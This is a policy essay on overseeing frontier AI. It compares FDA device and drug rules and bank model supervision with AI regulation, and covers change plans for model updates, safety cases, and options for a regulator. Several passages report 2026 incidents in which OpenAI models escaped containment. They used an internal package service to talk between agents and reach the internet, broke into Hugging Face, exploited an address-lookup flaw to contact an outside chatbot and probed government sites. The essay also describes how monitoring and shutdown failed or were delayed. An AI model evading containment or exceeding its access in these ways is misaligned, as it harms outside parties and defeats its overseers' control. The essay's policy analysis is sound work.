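The agencies in these four sectors have behaved alike often enough to support five predictions, which run to the end of 2029. However, four sectors are a small sample, and the bodies that oversee frontier AI have different powers from the FDA or a bank examiner. The confidence figures are rough judgements.

| Prediction | Confidence | What would refute it |
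|---|---|---|
| Pass marks will apply to stated uses, while general-purpose models face mainly duties to assess, document and report | 65% | A regulator sets a standard that every frontier model must meet before release, whatever its use |
| Detailed standards will appear in guidance or voluntary codes before any binding rule contains them | 85% | New York's AI office makes a specific safety test compulsory that no public body has yet recommended |
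| Agencies will exclude or postpone whatever fits their existing tests badly, most likely training and internal use | 70% | A regulator halts a training run, or sets conditions on it, under a standing rule |
| Developers will supply nearly all the evidence | 90% | An agency restricts a model because of tests it ran without the developer's agreement |
| Advance permission to change a model will cover only changes on a list | 60% | The FDA lets a device maker swap the foundation model whenever the device passes its benchmarks again |

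### Where the predictions come from

The FDA reviews a device for its intended use and a model used in a drug trial for its context of use, and a bank validates a model for its purpose. A frontier model has no single purpose, so a regulator would struggle to say what score is good enough. The main reason to doubt this prediction is Europe's AI Act, which puts its heaviest duties on models above a computing threshold and lets the Commission take a model off the market. But the act requires developers to assess and reduce risks without setting a score that a model must reach.

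Guidance has usually come before laws or formal rules. The FDA proposed change plans three years before Congress gave them a legal basis, and EASA published concept papers on trained software before it drafted rules. With frontier AI, New York, California and the EU passed laws first, but those laws leave open most of what a good risk assessment contains. US federal policy has softened. Earlier drafts of the June 2026 executive order reportedly gave the government 90 days of access to a new model, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, and the final version cut this to 30.

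The American banking agencies left generative and agentic AI out of their April guidance, and EASA postponed addressing it. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) notes that the EU has delayed its rules for high-risk systems, which include credit scoring, until December 2027. The paper, written shortly before the OCC's November framework, found no American supervisory template for controlling changes to agentic systems.

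Not every agency excludes new technology. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of AI trading agents, notes that Britain's principles for bank models cover AI. It also cites a December 2025 report in which FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator, defined AI agents and told firms to test and monitor them. The OCC returned to the subject after seven months. An exclusion will probably last longest for activities like AI training, where no agency has a test to apply and no company has to ask permission.

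In all four sectors, companies produce most of the evidence that regulators use. They run the trials, collect the images and backtest the loan models. The record predicts the same for frontier AI, where the companies responsible for last summer's two escapes were the ones that told the public about them. The European Commission is the body most likely to prove this prediction wrong, because since August it has had the power to evaluate a model itself. It began by sending questions to OpenAI and Anthropic.

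Device plans, drug protocols and the AI Act's exemption for predetermined changes all depend on describing a change before making it. *Update Opacity* (2026) suggests that the act's approach to changes could serve as a general template that companies could adopt voluntarily for any AI system. There is now some experimental evidence on whether a frontier model could satisfy such a template.

### A monthly update in 5,000 products

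Suppose a developer releases a new version of its frontier model every month. Other companies have built the model into 5,000 products, from tax software to a hospital's appointment system. Together, these products use it to make 10 million decisions a day, such as how to categorize a claim. The developer wants to file a three-part change plan like those the FDA accepts for medical devices.

In the plan's description of modifications, the developer says that next month's version will answer medical questions better. The plan is meaningful only if that version changes little else.

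In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) devised a way to check whether an update changes a model's decisions outside its intended area. Before training, the developer describes the kinds of input that the update is meant to affect and publishes a digital fingerprint of the description, so that nobody can change it later without detection. After training, the old and new versions process the same traffic, and the developer counts how often their decisions differ outside the declared area. The developer doesn't need to know the correct answers, because the check only compares the two versions.

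Researchers trained several kinds of update on models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, and tested them mainly on 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven domains. When they taught a model a subject or a policy using a common fine-tuning method that takes little compute, only about 7 to 36 per cent of the decisions that changed were in the declared area.

In the invented example, medical questions are 5 per cent of the traffic, or 500,000 decisions a day, and the new version changes 30 per cent of them, or 150,000. If these 150,000 changes are 30 per cent of all changes, another 350,000 decisions a day change outside medicine, an average of 70 for each product. If they are only 10 per cent, 1.35 million decisions a day change outside medicine, about 14 per cent of all non-medical decisions.

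An ordinary accuracy test can miss this. One of the medical updates that Usama and Qadir trained raised accuracy outside medicine by 1.1 percentage points, so it looked harmless. But 7.7 per cent of the decisions outside medicine had switched between right and wrong. Together, these figures imply that about 4.4 per cent went from wrong to right and 3.3 per cent from right to wrong. A company whose product relied on that 3.3 per cent would be worse off, even though average accuracy rose.

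Usama and Qadir also found a remedy that works for some products. During training, the developer penalises the new model for departing from the old one's decisions on a set of unlabelled questions in the format customers use. This cut the unintended changes from the subject updates by a factor of three to seven. They could then certify, from a few hundred to a few thousand examples, that no more than 5 per cent of decisions outside the declared area had changed. On one of the two main models, the remedy also removed part of the update's small medical gain.

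A limit of 5 per cent would still allow 475,000 changed decisions a day in the example, so a regulator might want a much lower limit for a hospital. The method also fails on open-ended conversation, where none of the updates could be certified. Even with the model unchanged, processing the same questions in different batches altered the substance of 11 to 21 per cent of its replies. A list of planned changes is therefore realistic for a product that picks from fixed options, at least on models of the size tested, but not yet for a chatbot.

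Much of the modification protocol carries over to frontier AI. The developer can fix its pass marks before training, compare each version with the last one and with a fixed reference, and keep the old version ready in case the new one fails. It can also set limits on dangerous abilities, such as how much the model helps a novice break into computers, because those limits don't depend on the customer's product.

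Checking quality in every product is harder. If the developer tested each of the 5,000 products monthly, with a 1 in 100 chance of a false alarm per test, it would get about 50 false alarms a month. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a month at 5 per cent, it would have to make each test a thousand times less likely to raise one, and the tests would then miss most small declines.

The developer could leave testing to its customers and give them three months to finish, but it would then have to run four versions at once. If government officials spent the full 30 days that the June order allows on every monthly version, they would always be testing one, and each version would be a month old before even the developer's trusted partners received it.

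A developer might ask the regulator to judge the training method instead, as a bank can validate its procedure for retraining a loan model. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) treats the accuracy of a retrained system as a property of the "recipe" that produces it, since a test of one version does not show how accurate the next will be. It observes that neither the FDA nor the EU explicitly asks how often a recipe produces a bad version. Measuring that rate would take a long time. If twelve monthly versions in a row passed every test, the developer could claim with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than about 22 per cent of versions would fail. Even that claim assumes the recipe stayed the same all year, and frontier developers change theirs constantly.

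**Impact assessment.** A device maker can weigh the risks of an update because it knows who uses the device and why. The developer in the example doesn't know how 5,000 companies use its model's answers, and those companies don't know what changed in training. The developer could assess the model's dangerous abilities and known weaknesses, and each company could assess its own product, but someone would have to require them to exchange the results.

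Nobody in that arrangement would be responsible for the combined effect. If each of the 5,000 companies trained its own model and had a 1 per cent chance of releasing a bad update in any month, about 50 products would fail each month, and 100 would almost never fail in the same month. If they all used the same model, with the same 1 per cent chance of a bad update, the average would still be 50 a month, but all 5,000 products would fail together about once every eight years. FDA change plans don't cover this risk because each one concerns a single device.

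If developers can't list their changes, a regulator could judge each change by its size. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes this for AI that government agencies use to make decisions. An agency would have to give notice of, and explain, any update that significantly affected outcomes, reasoning or the people concerned, but not minor updates. The paper suggests running the same test cases through the old and new versions and comparing the models' internal activity, to see whether the reasoning has shifted. For a frontier model, the hard part is deciding how large a shift must be to matter. Canada's bank regulator left that decision to the banks.

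### Who would challenge the developer?

Bank supervisors expect effective challenge from people with expertise, independence and standing. Frontier developers employ people with the expertise, but independence and standing are harder to secure, as OpenAI's arrangements show. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership can accept or reject the advice. A board committee oversees those decisions. Advisers whose superiors can reject their recommendations have less standing than a validator who can stop a release. JPMorgan's reviewers were formally separate from the traders, which suggests that formal separation alone does not ensure effective challenge.

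Outsiders could provide independent scrutiny. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published their own reports on the incident, but they depended on OpenAI for access, and neither could have stopped a release.

Banks that buy access to a frontier model can do less to validate it than they might expect. *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* (2025) adapts the older US validation steps for language models, so that a bank's reviewers examine the choice of model, the wording of prompts, and how well the system resists attack. They can do much of this from outside the developer. But *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) points out that model risk management assumes a validated model stays stable between reviews, and a bank that buys access to a frontier model may not control when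 it changes.

The American Banker opinion article *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* goes further, calling traditional validation before use "nearly impossible" for such tools. This claim is too strong for narrow tasks. A bank that pays its vendor to keep one version available can test that version on 2,000 past customer complaints and know fairly well how it will sort new ones. The bank would have to repeat the test when the vendor retires the version, and it might miss security fixes until then.

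### Harm before there is a product

Even a perfect change plan would start too late for some of the most serious problems of 2026, because a frontier model can cause harm while its developer is still training or testing it. A medical device is usually harmless until a hospital uses it.

In the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's models used an internal service for distributing software packages, first as a message board between agents that were supposed to be separate, and then as a route to the internet. The model chiefly responsible was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A regulator that approved models for release would not have received an application for it.

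The same month, OpenAI described a different problem in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). It had let some of its staff use a model built for long tasks, and the model failed in ways that its pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI withdrew access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access. This is close to what a regulator would want from a company, but it happened before most regulators would look.

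In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company said its largest planned run remained on hold. It had preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability, at which its own framework requires safeguards during development as well as at release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting that framework.

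On 20 September, an agent training on search tasks found a flaw in the system that translates internet addresses and used the flaw to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the job ran for about two and a half hours before anyone stopped it. In August the company had told its teams to pause an activity if they couldn't dismiss a top-priority alert within 30 minutes. If that rule covered this alert, the teams let the job run well past the limit.

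OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* linked the pause to agents that had probed government websites and reported that it was the company's second in three months.

### OpenAI's safety cases

During the pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should need structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an organised argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and notes that safety-critical industries have long relied on such cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed that developers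 use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, as well as to release. OpenAI calls the full version "an aspirational north star" and doubts that it can soon match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

In a safety case for a training run, a developer might claim that nobody outside the laboratory will be harmed even if the model tries to escape. The developer would support this with three narrower claims: the model can't reach the internet, monitors will notice if it does, and staff can stop it in time. The July escape disproved the claim about the internet. The September escape disproved it again and weakened the claim about stopping the model in time, though the monitoring worked. Dividing the safety case into separate claims at least makes it clear which part has failed.

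OpenAI has since changed all three parts. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. Research models train without an internet connection, and if a monitor detects that one has reached the internet anyway, the system stops the job automatically. A central control can also halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That control would have helped in September only if the order had come sooner, because most of the delay fell between the alert and the decision to stop. The automatic stop is therefore probably the more valuable change.

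According to 日本時事新聞, the same document explains why research can be riskier than public release. Models in research have not finished their safety training, and they perform huge numbers of actions that no person checks. OpenAI may also combine them on a larger scale than customers do, and it once set 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. Internal deployment brings another jump in risk because staff use the model outside the sealed environment, with access to the internet and the company's messages and source code.

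OpenAI accepted long delays to put these substantial measures in place, but it wrote and reviewed the safety argument itself and decided when to resume. In Britain, by contrast, an offshore oil platform can't operate until a regulator has accepted its safety case. The documents OpenAI prepares for regulators also focus on later stages. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its duties under Californian and European law, applies to models it has released and only in some cases to those it uses internally.

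The FDA's power to halt drug trials is a closer parallel to containing a research model than the change plan is. Before a company first gives a new drug to people, it must file an application and wait 30 days, during which the FDA can put the trial on hold. The FDA can also stop a trial that is under way. Like containment, this power is meant to protect people from a product that nobody has yet shown to be safe, although trial participants consent to the risk and Hugging Face did not. None of the FDA's advice on AI draws on this power, since the advice concerns models that help to test drugs. A legislature that wanted to bring training under an existing doctrine could start by requiring a developer to file its containment plan and letting a regulator put the run on hold.

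### Four proposals

People who want more oversight of frontier AI disagree about who should provide it. Most proposals use one of four arrangements or a mixture of them.

| | Expertise | Speed | Risk of capture | Legal authority in the US | Gaps between agencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | Reviewers must judge whole models | Slow if every version needs review | Large firms can afford the process more easily than newcomers | Needs Congress | Uses still fall to other regulators |
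| Continuous supervision | Examiners learn by working closely with firms | No wait before release | High, as the same people meet for years | Exists for banks, not developers | Products built on the model |
| Sector regulators | Strong on uses, weak on models | Depends on the sector | Spread over many agencies | Exists for many uses | Training, general chatbots, shared failures |
| New dedicated agency | Can concentrate scarce staff, many from developers | Slow to set up | One small industry to regulate | Needs Congress | Must divide work with existing agencies |

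**Approval.** In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed a federal agency that would sort algorithms by risk and could keep the most dangerous off the market until their makers showed they were safe. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist and historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell were more cautious in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They thought that regulators would have trouble defining the product, that the harms were too uncertain for ordinary risk estimates, and that too many companies were involved in building and using a model. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues for seriously considering approval, but only after governments have laid the groundwork.

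The best argument for approval is that a developer has a strong reason to answer questions while its product is off the market. The FDA used that leverage when it put every submission for one type of radiology software on hold. The hardest objection to answer is that there is no accepted trial for whether a general-purpose model is safe, whereas an agency can refuse a drug because a trial failed. Approval based on a weak test could falsely reassure people.

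Supporters can reply that the FDA also began with a weak test, since it judged only the safety of drugs until 1962. A first licence for frontier models could cover only hacking and biological weapons, for which governments already run evaluations. It could also apply only to models more capable than any already approved, so most monthly updates would need no review. This is a good reply on speed and expertise, but two problems remain. The June order rules out a mandatory licence under its own authority, so requiring one would take an act of Congress. A check at release would also miss the research models that caused the trouble in July.

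**Supervision.** Patrick Harker, who ran the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia for a decade, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners have tools for keeping banks' AI safe even though federal guidance stopped short of rules. Harker writes about banks that use AI, and *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) extends the idea to the companies that develop it. The paper borrows from the rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis, which made banks hold buffers and undergo stress tests. It proposes buffers for risk that builds up inside developers and a reporting system that connects people who discover a danger to those who can defend against it.

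Examiners at a frontier developer could see training and internal use as they happen, which no approval office could do. The comparison with banks is weaker on capital buffers. A bank's capital can absorb a loss because the loss is in money, but a developer can't set aside anything that would undo a break-in at another company. It could reserve computing capacity for monitoring to help prevent one. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much computing as the activity being monitored, and a supervisor could require a developer to have that capacity in place before a run begins.

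The main objection is that supervisors often see a problem and fail to make the firm fix it. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open findings when it collapsed, and two of the agencies have since made it harder for examiners to criticize banks. The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has urged regulators to scrap such policies, warning that they could obstruct oversight of AI risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. Supervisors can also become too familiar with the firms they oversee. The Government Accountability Office has raised concerns that the FDIC does not require its case managers to rotate between banks, American Banker reports.

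Supporters can answer that these faults lie in the design of American bank supervision, and that a new law could avoid them. It could let examiners order a fix before any loss occurs, and rotate examiners between companies every few years. But with only a handful of frontier developers, rotation would not offer much variety.

Britain has chosen to have sector regulators oversee AI. Each regulator knows what harm looks like in its field and already has the power to act there. Most people harmed by AI will probably be harmed through a particular use, such as bad drug advice or an unfair loan refusal, and these agencies can trace the cause better than a general AI office could.

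But the break-in at Hugging Face didn't belong to any sector, and a bad monthly update could damage dozens of sectors at once while each regulator saw only its own part. Agencies also disagree about what their rules cover. Under the British principles a bank's model risk rules cover AI, while the American guidance excludes agents, so one bank could get two different answers about the same system. A technical body such as Britain's AI Security Institute can share what it knows about models with every regulator, which answers the objection about expertise. But it doesn't give regulators authority over the developer, and giving the technical body that authority would turn it into something like a new agency.

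Tutt wanted a new agency dedicated to regulating algorithms, partly because knowledge of them would otherwise be scattered. The case is stronger for frontier AI because few people can judge a model, and ten agencies would compete to hire them. A single agency could also follow a model from training to release, which none of the other arrangements does fully.

Critics can object that the agency would be prone to capture, because many of its staff would come from a few developers, might hope to return to them, and would depend on them for access to the models. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission inherited its predecessor's staff and rules, which suggests a further problem. An agency assembled from NIST's testers and the NSA's evaluators would probably start with their reliance on voluntary access and their focus on hacking.

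Supporters can reply that every option has to recruit from the same small pool of candidates, and that separating safety from promotion was worthwhile even when the rules stayed the same. Inheriting staff and rules is also faster. The nuclear regulator opened about three months after Congress created it because its staff and rules already existed. An agency that designed its own test from scratch would take years, and a developer releasing monthly updates might issue dozens of versions in that time.

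OpenAI supports part of this agenda. In October, its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for harmonised rules on transparency and stronger public institutions that can evaluate models before deployment. Developers' support makes a law easier to pass, but established companies may also prefer a regulator whose tests they helped to write. Their support for a power to stop training runs would be a useful sign of how much oversight they would accept, because a regulator's decision to use that power would hurt them most.
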